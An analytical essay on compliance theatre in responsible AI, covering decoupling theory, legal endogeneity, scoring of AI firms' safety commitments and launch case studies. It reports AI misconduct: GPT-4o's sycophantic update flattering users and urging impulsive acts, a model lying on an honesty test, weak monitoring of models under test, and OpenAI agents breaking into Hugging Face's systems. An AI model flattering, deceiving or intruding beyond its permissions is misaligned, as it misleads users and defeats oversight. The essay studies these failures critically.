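Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many of an organisation's departments, committees and procedures exist because outsiders consider them the proper way to run an organisation, rather than because they help coordinate its work, which is the usual explanation. Public opinion, professional training and the courts' ideas of negligence all push organisations to adopt them. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, even if the organisation's work gets no better. When safety and pollution became public issues, for instance, organisations added programmes and specialists for them.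 Responsible AI teams, which also owe much to outside pressure, seem to fit this pattern.

Structures adopted for this reason often get in the way of the work, because general rules suit some cases badly. Meyer and Rowan considered several ways an organisation could respond. It could reject the structure, but it would lose outside support. It could admit that the structure doesn't suit its work, but then the structure would no longer give it legitimacy. It could promise reform, but it would be conceding that its present arrangements were inadequate.

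It is easier to keep the structure and avoid comparing it too closely with the work. Managers leave the details to professionals, set vague goals and collect little information about results. Hospitals, Meyer and Rowan wrote, "treat, not cure, patients". Similarly, the hiring company might report how many products its responsible AI team had reviewed without counting how many had changed.

Meyer and Rowan expected paperwork and practice to diverge less where outsiders can judge the output. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught a particular graduate badly. Some qualities of an AI product can be easy for outsiders to judge while others are hard. Recruiters notice at once if a hiring tool is slow, but a rejected applicant cannot tell whether it was fair. The company may therefore check the tool's speed rigorously and its fairness loosely.

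The theory also predicts that organisations in the same industry will have similar formal structures but quite different practices. If so, the fact that two AI companies both have principles, a review board and model cards is weak evidence that they build products in the same way.

Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions with examples but did not measure how common decoupling was. Many of the examples were schools and hospitals, which can survive poor results more easily than most companies can. But competition pushes a company to improve only the qualities its customers can see and care about, and customers may neither see nor care whether the product is fair to rejected applicants.

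### Policy without practice, and practice without result

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers had focused on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked the gap between means and ends, which they considered more common and more consequential. In a means-ends gap, people carry out the policy, but it does little to achieve its goal.

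The hiring company could have a policy-practice gap if it required managers to consider an impact assessment before every launch. An impact assessment describes whom a system might harm and what the company will do about it. A specialist might write 30 pages, including a warning that the tool ranks older applicants too low. But if the launch software checks only that someone has attached a file, the vice-president could approve the launch without opening it.

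A means-ends gap can appear even when everyone does what the company promised. Suppose engineers test the tool on 100 qualified men and 50 qualified women. It shortlists 60 of the men (60%) and 20 of the women (40%), so it fails the 90% requirement. The engineers retrain it until it shortlists 27 of the women (54%), and it passes. But recruiters phone only the first 20 people on the list, and the seven added women are all near the bottom. Recruiters phone 18 of the men (18%) and two of the women (4%) both before and after the change, so the engineers' honest testing and retraining leave no applicant better off.

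Compliance is compliance theatre only when it leaves the product unchanged, as when nobody reads a completed assessment. Whether an unread assessment also breaks the company's policy depends on the policy's wording. If the policy requires only that someone complete an assessment, the company has followed it, even though the assessment did not serve its purpose. A company can therefore stop breaching its policy by rewriting it, even if the assessments still go unread.

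Ali and colleagues considered AI ethics a likely case of means-ends decoupling, in which organisations carry out policies that do little to achieve their goals. They drew on Bromley and Powell to explain that pressure for transparency makes an ignored policy look like a moral failure, which gives organisations more reason to carry their policies out. Means-ends decoupling is more likely where results are hard to measure and where people inside an organisation champion an outside cause, and both conditions apply to responsible AI.

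Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the organisations they audited did not carry out. An auditor who saw just one recommendation out of 50 rejected would count towards that figure, so it doesn't show what share of recommendations organisations ignored.

Closing the gap between policy and practice can widen the gap between practice and its intended results. Frank Wijen argued this about sustainability standards, and *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) responds to his paper. Strict, uniform rules make people comply, but they work badly when conditions vary. If the hiring company paid engineers a bonus for passing the shortlist test, they would probably run it every time, even for customers whose recruiters phone only the first few names.

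Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling to make organisations more complex, keep them in perpetual reform and divert resources from their main goals. The hiring company might respond to complaints by adding a second fairness metric, then a committee to reconcile the two, and still not find out whom recruiters phone. Researchers can also overlook outcomes. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges scholars of corporate social responsibility to study how companies' activities affect society and the environment, as well as whether companies carry them out. Researchers on responsible AI need to do the same, since so few of the practitioner studies measured products.

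### What practitioners say about documents and checklists

Studies from 2018 to 2022 often found that companies had no records of responsible AI work, according to Deng and colleagues. Since then, some companies have turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits.

In studies from 2020 to 2025, some practitioners feared that their procedures were becoming "check-the-box" exercises, and they blamed a lack of time and staff. Documentation often became a compliance task, and fairness evaluations could be done for show. These are mostly practitioners' own impressions, and few researchers have compared the documents with the products they describe. But the explanation is plausible, because completing a form takes less time than fixing the problem it covers, and an overworked team can let a review become a formality without meaning to.

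Ahlawat and colleagues describe how even a well-designed measurement can leave the product unchanged. One ethics team added a fairness metric to its company's platform for A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a product. Engineers could then see a change's effect on fairness next to its effect on business metrics. A participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Elsewhere in the interviews, a participant said that product teams had not given the ethics staff access to a version of the system that matched what users saw, so the staff had to write their own software to collect outputs from the live product. Testing the version they were offered could have produced an accurate report on a system that nobody used.

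In a sign of improvement, some practitioners now have performance targets that reward good documentation, which gives them a reason to keep doing a laborious job that used to earn them little credit. However, Deng and colleagues cite only two studies for this change, and an engineer could meet such a target by clearly documenting the same bias in every release without fixing it. A target that also counted the problems the team had fixed would be harder to meet through documentation alone.

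A document can also be useful without affecting the launch. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had come across models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left. Their teams recorded each model's data, uses and owners to help them decide what to investigate. A model card that the vice-president never opens might save an engineer weeks of work two years later, but it would still be misleading for the company to present it as a check on the launch.

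Adapting a checklist can strengthen or weaken it. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which data scientists and product managers rewrote the items on a fairness checklist to suit their own products and tools. In earlier studies, practitioners had rarely used such checklists in their daily work. Rewriting can make a vague question answerable, but a team can also drop the question it least wants to answer. Comparing the original checklist with the rewritten one would show which had happened.

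### How a company's paperwork becomes the legal standard

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that regulators and courts often come to accept a procedure as compliance even when it has no effect. She studied employment discrimination law in the United States, which banned discrimination without specifying in detail what employers had to do. Employers and their personnel departments responded by creating their own policies and procedures. Judges then began to treat these as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, even where its practices had not changed.

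Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to regulate supply part of its content. In Ahlawat and colleagues' summary of the later stages, judges first mention a company's procedures in their decisions, then describe those procedures as relevant to whether the company complied, and may eventually accept them as compliance.

Suppose a rejected applicant sues the hiring company for discrimination, and the judge notes that the company holds fairness reviews. In a later case, another judge counts the reviews in the company's favour. After enough such cases, a judge may dismiss a claim because the reviews exist, without asking whether they have ever changed the tool. New York City's law on hiring tools requires a bias audit but no particular result, so people could similarly mistake a completed audit for evidence that a tool is fair.

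A judge can reasonably give some weight to a company's review of its hiring tool, but the right amount changes as reviews spread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all hiring tools are fair, and that 90% of companies with fair tools review them, compared with 20% of companies with unfair ones. A reviewed tool then has a 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, chance of being fair. Once lawyers start advising every client to hold a review, the share among companies with unfair tools might rise to 80%. The chance that a reviewed tool is fair would then fall to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. Reviews would become less informative while judges were getting used to relying on them.

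Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that AI policy is clearly subject to legal endogeneity. Deng and colleagues say only that similar dynamics may already be emerging, and their caution seems right. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed engineers, managers and researchers, and deliberately did not recruit legal or policy teams. Their interviews show companies building procedures that a court might one day defer to, but they can't show that courts defer to them.

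### Two views of corporate privacy

Privacy is the best-studied precedent because companies were hiring privacy specialists well before they had responsible AI teams. In their 2015 book *Privacy on the Ground*, the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan gave a fairly hopeful account based on interviews with leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and Europe. They found that some officers had gained real influence over their companies and pushed them beyond the legal minimum. Ahlawat and colleagues describe the methods such staff used, including internal audits and dedicated engineering teams.

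Ari Waldman, another legal scholar, was much more pessimistic in *Industry Unbound* (2021), concluding that the work of privacy specialists at technology companies "ends up serving corporate surveillance interests", even though many of them cared about privacy. Waldman spoke to these specialists and to engineers and others involved in design. The companies limited the specialists' contact with product teams and emphasised procedures and extensive documentation over any particular result.

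Waldman also applied Edelman's theory to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, such as its "legitimate interests". The law gives little detail about what that means, so the company's own lawyers and compliance staff interpret it first. They can write a careful justification for collecting the data, and the company then has both the data and a document showing that it considered privacy.

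The two accounts differ partly because the researchers spoke to different people. A chief privacy officer knows which policies and audits the company has introduced, while an engineer knows whether anyone raised privacy during product design. Officers with a reputation for leadership are also likely to work at companies that take privacy seriously.

The researchers also had different ideas of success. If a privacy officer persuades a company to delete location records after 30 days instead of keeping them indefinitely, Bamberger and Mulligan's approach would show the improvement. If the company meanwhile starts collecting location data in ten more products, Waldman's approach would show that it is watching its users more closely than before, despite the new deletion rule.

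Neither approach can show what the companies would have done without privacy staff. They might have collected the same data and kept it forever, in which case the staff achieved something even on Waldman's evidence. Or the staff may have made collection easier to defend, so that the companies collected more. Settling this would require comparing design decisions at similar companies with strong and weak privacy offices.

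Product teams usually kept the final decision even at companies with established reviews, and on this important point the evidence on responsible AI is closer to Waldman's account. Interviewing the head of responsible AI is therefore a poor way to find out what a company does, and an interviewer should also ask the engineers what they changed.

### Questions an outsider could ask

A customer, auditor or regulator can use the questions below to evaluate an impact assessment, fairness test or model card that a company presents as a safeguard. They don't need to know anyone's motives to do so.

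| Question | Sign of a real check | Sign of theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Has the document ever delayed or changed a release? | Dated versions record a problem, a change to the product and a new test. | Every product passed at the first attempt and launched on schedule. |
| Who can refuse to sign? | Someone outside the product team can refuse, has done so and still has the job. | The person signing confirms only that the form is complete. |
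| What happens after a bad result? | A rule written in advance holds the launch or requires a recorded exception. | The product team meets to decide whether the result was really bad. |

If a company has made few releases, the fact that its review process has never changed one is weak evidence that the process is ineffective. Suppose an effective review would change one release in ten, independently of the others. The chance that it would change none of the first five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so an outsider could conclude almost nothing from five unchanged releases. The chance that it would change none of the first 40 is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so 40 unchanged releases would be good reason to suspect that the review has no effect.

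Even 40 clean reviews could have an innocent explanation, because teams that expect a review may avoid problems earlier. At some of the companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, product teams knew a review was coming and had to think about possible harms in advance. The outsider should ask for examples of early designs that a team changed because it expected the review. If nobody can produce one, this explanation is much less convincing.

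A review may also change a product without addressing the reviewers' main concern. One ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused to limit a feature it expected to sell well but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere, so the risk that most worried the ethics team remained. An outsider should compare the problems the reviewers ranked highest with the ones the company fixed.

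Companies often postpone fixes to a later release, which is sensible if the work takes months and the harm is minor. The fix should then be in place by the next assessment. If the same gap between men and women is listed as a "known issue" in four consecutive releases, the company is recording the problem but apparently has no procedure for solving it.

Outsiders seldom have access to the records they would need to tell whether compliance changed a product. A large customer could ask for them before signing a contract, and a regulator could demand the files for releases chosen at random. If the company chose the releases, it could present only the one launch it delayed. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies to justify trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, instead of relying on rigid templates. Companies could still write polished justifications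 for doing nothing, so the regulator would also have to examine the product.

### Theatre without deceit

Compliance theatre can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Meyer and Rowan thought decoupled organisations depended on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which people assume their colleagues are doing their jobs properly and, out of tact, don't check.

At the hiring company, the specialist who writes the impact assessment may assume that the vice-president reads it, while the vice-president may assume that the specialist would call about anything serious. A salesperson then truthfully tells customers that every release undergoes a fairness review, and the customers believe in a safeguard that doesn't exist, even though all three employees are sincere.

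Some companies do only pretend to follow their policies. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the separation could be intentional or unplanned. An ineffective review is therefore not enough evidence to accuse a company of ethics washing.

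*Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* argues that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show, contrary to the usual assumption that they mean what they say. If a regulator and a company both see a fairness review as being for show, neither has deceived the other, but applicants who trust the review have still been misled.

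Whether a company is pretending or sincere affects what might help. A company that is pretending has little reason to stop unless it risks a penalty or exposure. Sincere staff may change what they do once someone shows them that 40 reviews have altered nothing. If the vice-president sees that figure and the company still advertises its reviews as a safeguard, the claim is much harder to call an honest mistake.

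## Do leading AI companies keep their published safety commitments?

Outsiders can rarely see whether a review changed a product, but they can compare what a company promised with what it later published. Researchers have scored companies this way. Based on those scores, the leading developers appear able to document most, but not all, of what they promised the White House in 2023. Four companies have weakened or dropped a much more demanding promise, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous to handle.

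### The White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. Eight companies had joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each criterion. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

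The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 criteria (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership could earn a company two points for sharing information, which explains a small part of that gap.

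One criterion concerns the authority that responsible AI staff often lack. The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. To get the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. Google passed because its team carried out ethics reviews before launches.

Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The average score was 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which received full marks by default in the results because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero gives 17%.

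Points awarded by default also raised the best result, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images. Companies got full marks if their main models produced neither. Anthropic received four points this way. Without those criteria, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%.

### When silence counts as failure

A company scored zero on a criterion if its documents fell short or if the researchers found no relevant documents. For Apple, they found enough evidence on four criteria, inadequate evidence on 12 and none on 14, so its published score is 4/30, or 13%. Excluding the 14 criteria with no evidence would raise the score to 4/16, or 25%.

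Three of Apple's blanks are failures, however. One of the eight commitments was to report publicly on matters including appropriate uses, inappropriate uses and risks to society, and Apple published nothing on these three. Treating only the other 11 blanks as unknown gives 4/19, or 21%.

The table applies the same three methods to four companies, using the reasons that Wang and colleagues gave for each score.

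| Company | Criteria met | No evidence found | Silence is failure | Silence is unknown | Silence is failure only where the promise was to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 1 | 83% | 86% | 86% |
| Cohere | 13 | 6 | 43% | 54% | 54% |
| Adobe | 11 | 10 | 37% | 55% | 48% |
| Apple | 4 | 14 | 13% | 25% | 21% |

The top and bottom places are secure. Even if Apple had kept all 11 promises that it had no duty to publish anything about, it would score only 15 out of 30. The order in the middle is less certain, since Adobe finishes behind Cohere by two of the three methods and narrowly ahead by the third.

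Counting silence as unknown rewards companies for hiding things. If Apple deleted every document behind its 12 inadequate results, those results would also count as unknown, and its score would rise from 25% to 100%. Counting silence as failure gives companies a reason to publish, but it can also penalise a company for keeping security arrangements secret, which may be sensible. Three numbers for each company would be more informative: promises met, promises where the evidence fell short, and promises nobody outside can judge.

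### The AI Safety Index

No company scored above a C+ in the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a third-party review of nine AI companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. American public radio carried WBUR's report on the review, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), in July 2026.

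| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Each area counts equally towards the overall score. Anthropic's six grades were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 and average 2.55. The published score of 2.66 is slightly higher, apparently because the reviewers' averages were rounded down to letter grades. The D+ was for existential safety, meaning plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Without that area, Anthropic's letter grades would average 2.8, a B-.

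Small changes in the grades therefore deserve little attention. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed another C+ by 0.02 points. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer. Any of these changes might explain the drop. Outsiders cannot check, because individual reviewers' grades are confidential and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a reason for every score.

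The index also measures more than whether companies keep their commitments. Companies earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that made very few commitments could therefore keep them all and still receive a failing grade.

Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and the institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Some reviewers found little to evaluate about how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation.

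Some of the people behind the index are not detached observers. Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, in its coverage of criticism of OpenAI's revised framework. One of the seven reviewers leads Encode, whose general counsel disputed OpenAI's reading of that framework in February 2026. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and averaging limits any one person's influence. Still, the index is more persuasive where it cites a public document than where it relies on the panel's overall impression.

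### Breaking, narrowing and rewriting a promise

A company can retreat from a commitment by breaking it, reading it narrowly, or amending it, though critics often call any retreat a broken promise. The hiring company promised to test its tool before every major release. It breaks the promise if it launches a major release without the test, reads it narrowly if it skips the test and calls the release minor, and amends it if it deletes the word "every" and then launches. All three can put the same untested tool on the market, but an outsider would need evidence of the company's conduct to show a breach, an argument about the promise's meaning to show a narrow reading, and two dated versions of the text to show an amendment.

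Missed deadlines are the easiest breaches to establish. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul were due by the next summit, in February 2025. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had both made that promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither had published a framework by June 2026. xAI produced a draft in time, but it consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came six months late, as Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts. (Gallagher wrote the essay for the Midas Project, OpenAI's accuser in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.)

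xAI's August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Gallagher lists this as a case of ignoring the rules, but xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, which makes it a dispute about interpretation. xAI's position looks weak, because if the limit exists to catch models that might deceive their operators, there is little reason to exempt a model that writes and runs code.

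In February 2026, Google relied on a narrow reading of its framework when it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If Google did the further evaluations before launch, it may have kept its commitment to evaluate, but users had no published results to confirm it.

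The White House commitments left even more room for interpretation. The July 2023 version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose models trailed GPT-4 could have argued that the commitments did not apply to it. Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model anyway.

A narrow reading of a commitment can be correct, and companies need some way to settle cases their rules did not foresee. But a reading published before the company has a product waiting is more believable than one that first appears alongside the launch it permits, as in OpenAI's explanation of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

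### Two rewritten frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have both openly changed the text of their frameworks, and both changes concern what a company should do when its competitors are less careful.

| | Earlier text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised April 2025 | OpenAI may release a model only if the remaining risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower. | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. |
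| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, revised February 2026 | Anthropic must pause training more powerful models if its safety measures cannot keep up. | Anthropic will consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. |

OpenAI attached four conditions to its new clause. Before adjusting anything, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". OpenAI seems to reason that withholding a dangerous capability protects few people once a rival has made it widely available.

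That reasoning is sound for a single company but troubling when applied across an industry. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, the least careful developer sets the minimum for every company with such a clause. The condition on overall risk gives limited protection, because each developer can honestly conclude that its own release adds little to the danger others have already created. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute warned that conditions of this kind encourage a race to the bottom. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is more useful, since it would at least let outsiders see when OpenAI had relied on the clause.

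Anthropic's change went further because it removed a promise instead of adding an exception. Its original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the first version included a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has other obligations, including a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for external review of those reports.

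Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because a dangerous test result could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result.

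Strict rules do have this problem, and Lipsky would have recognised it. When a measurement has severe consequences, the people making it have a reason to skew the result, so a weaker rule may produce more honest tests. But the same argument also supports keeping the strict rule and having outsiders do the measuring. Anthropic's new external reviews would have been compatible with its old promise to pause.

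Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Their case does not depend on whether Anthropic had reached the point where it had to pause, because a promise to pause has little effect until pausing becomes expensive. If the company can withdraw the promise at that moment, the customers, employees and legislators who relied on it never had much protection. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

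Anthropic's defenders can reply that it announced and explained the change, whereas quietly stretching the old wording would have misled people for longer. That is a good reason to prefer an open amendment to a hidden breach, but it offers little comfort to someone who wanted the pause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The new texts permit such a release in some circumstances, but they don't show that any company intends one.

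Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from commitments to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

A company can also raise its score by rewriting its commitments. If it keeps eight of its ten promises and deletes the other two, its score rises from 80% to 100% with no change in its products. A scorer can avoid this by holding companies to a fixed text, as Wang and colleagues did, or by grading the content of each new version, as the index does. Keeping up with new versions takes some effort because companies can revise them often. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026.

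### What a public score can reveal about engineering

Public scoring is good at finding gaps. Human uplift trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help, and the index's reviewers found none for any of the nine companies' main models. A survey can also show the order in which work happens. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

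However, companies earn most points by describing their engineering. Anthropic got credit for a programme to detect insider threats because its policy indicated that one existed, and Amazon got credit for internal testing because it described the testing. In Van Meter and Van Horn's terms, the scorers mostly see policy and infer performance. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

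A company may also earn a point for a commitment while acting in ways that work against it. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though they thought end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevented the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard because the commitment did not define what protecting children required.

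Safety benchmarks are more direct evidence about a product than company documents are, because they test how the model behaves. Alibaba Cloud did better on them than reviewers expected, although it had published no safety framework. A company's documents can therefore make its models seem safer or less safe than they are. But benchmarks cover only selected behaviour, and one reviewer compared passing them to having "basic functionality". They also cannot show whether a published commitment caused the result, since engineers may have made the model safer to satisfy customers or regulators.

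Outsiders have even less evidence about many newer products. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 of the agents had no published data from third-party testing. A scorer who relies on public documents would have to give these agents the same mark whether their engineers had tested them thoroughly or hardly at all.

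## What happens inside a company when a commitment meets a launch date?

Outsiders sometimes learn what happened before a launch when a company explains a failure, a document leaks or an employee talks to a reporter. Release dates mattered in some of the recent cases at OpenAI and Meta, but so did the evidence managers would accept and the detailed rules staff wrote under a general promise.

### The update that flattered its users

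On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's written Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

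During training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If its share falls to 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. A change like this can produce a flattering model even if nobody wants one, and each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial by itself.

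Before launch, the updated GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no launch test measured it.

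OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experts' unease was enough reason to hold back an update with good metrics. It released the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The testers were at a disadvantage because the checks that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to decide on launches. As a result, the rule against sycophancy had no check that could block a launch, and anyone who wanted to delay the update had to argue against the figures.

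Averaging could also hide a harm in those figures. Suppose 95% of the conversations in an A/B test are casual, and users prefer the new version in 55% of them. In the other 5%, users want serious personal advice and prefer the new version only 40% of the time. The new version still wins 54% of all comparisons and looks like an improvement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so if one user in 20 were seeking such advice, the average would conceal a worse result for 25 million people. People in distress might also prefer the flattering answer, in which case even separate figures for the advice conversations would not show the harm.

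By Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be minor. A rule that covered only major releases, like the hiring company's, might not have applied to it.

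These changes address the cause, since a tester's doubts can now hold up a launch. But OpenAI did not say how many testers have to object, or who decides whether their doubts are serious enough. Its account also does not identify who made the April decision or mention a deadline. Without a named person and some rule for weighing doubts, OpenAI could again launch a model that users like despite testers' unease.

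### A warning about models under test

The release schedule played a more obvious part in another case at OpenAI. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time.

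An executive who answers a warning with the release date has rejected it rather than overlooked it, though the newspaper describes the employees as ignored. Van Meter and Van Horn described organisations in which bad news never reaches the top. Here it seems to have reached the top, where the schedule took priority. According to a summary published with the article, OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report.

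It is less clear which commitment the executives were setting aside. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had argued that its framework required safeguards against misalignment only for models with long-range autonomy. If executives thought the models being tested lacked that autonomy, they could have rejected better monitoring without believing they were breaking a promise.

Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and most of them may come to nothing, even though the intrusion makes this one look prescient. A fair judgment of the decision depends on how many similar e-mails they had received and how long better monitoring would have taken. Two days would have been a modest precaution, but three months might have seemed excessive before July. Better monitoring also might not have stopped the agents in time.

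Still, a warning about monitoring deserves more attention than most, because a company that can't see what its models are doing during a test has few ways to check whether the other warnings are right.

### Meta's worked examples

At Meta, the written rules themselves were the problem. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (August 2025) disclosed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. A letter to Meta from Senator Markey's office quotes the document as saying it was acceptable "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The Decoder (2025) reports that one example let a chatbot describe an eight-year-old as a "work of art".

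Meta had promised the opposite in general terms when it joined other companies in making the White House commitments in 2023, which included protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children based on documents it had published by the end of 2024. If the standards were already in force then, Meta received that credit while its own rules permitted these conversations.

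For the people doing the training, the examples mattered more than the promise. A contractor rating a chatbot's reply can't tell from "protect children" exactly where the limit lies. With a worked example, the contractor can decide in seconds, and the resulting ratings can shape the model's behaviour.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist, according to the document cited in Global News's version of the Reuters report. Each of those reviews could have stopped a harmful rule, whereas each additional clearance in Oakland was another chance for a useful programme to stall.

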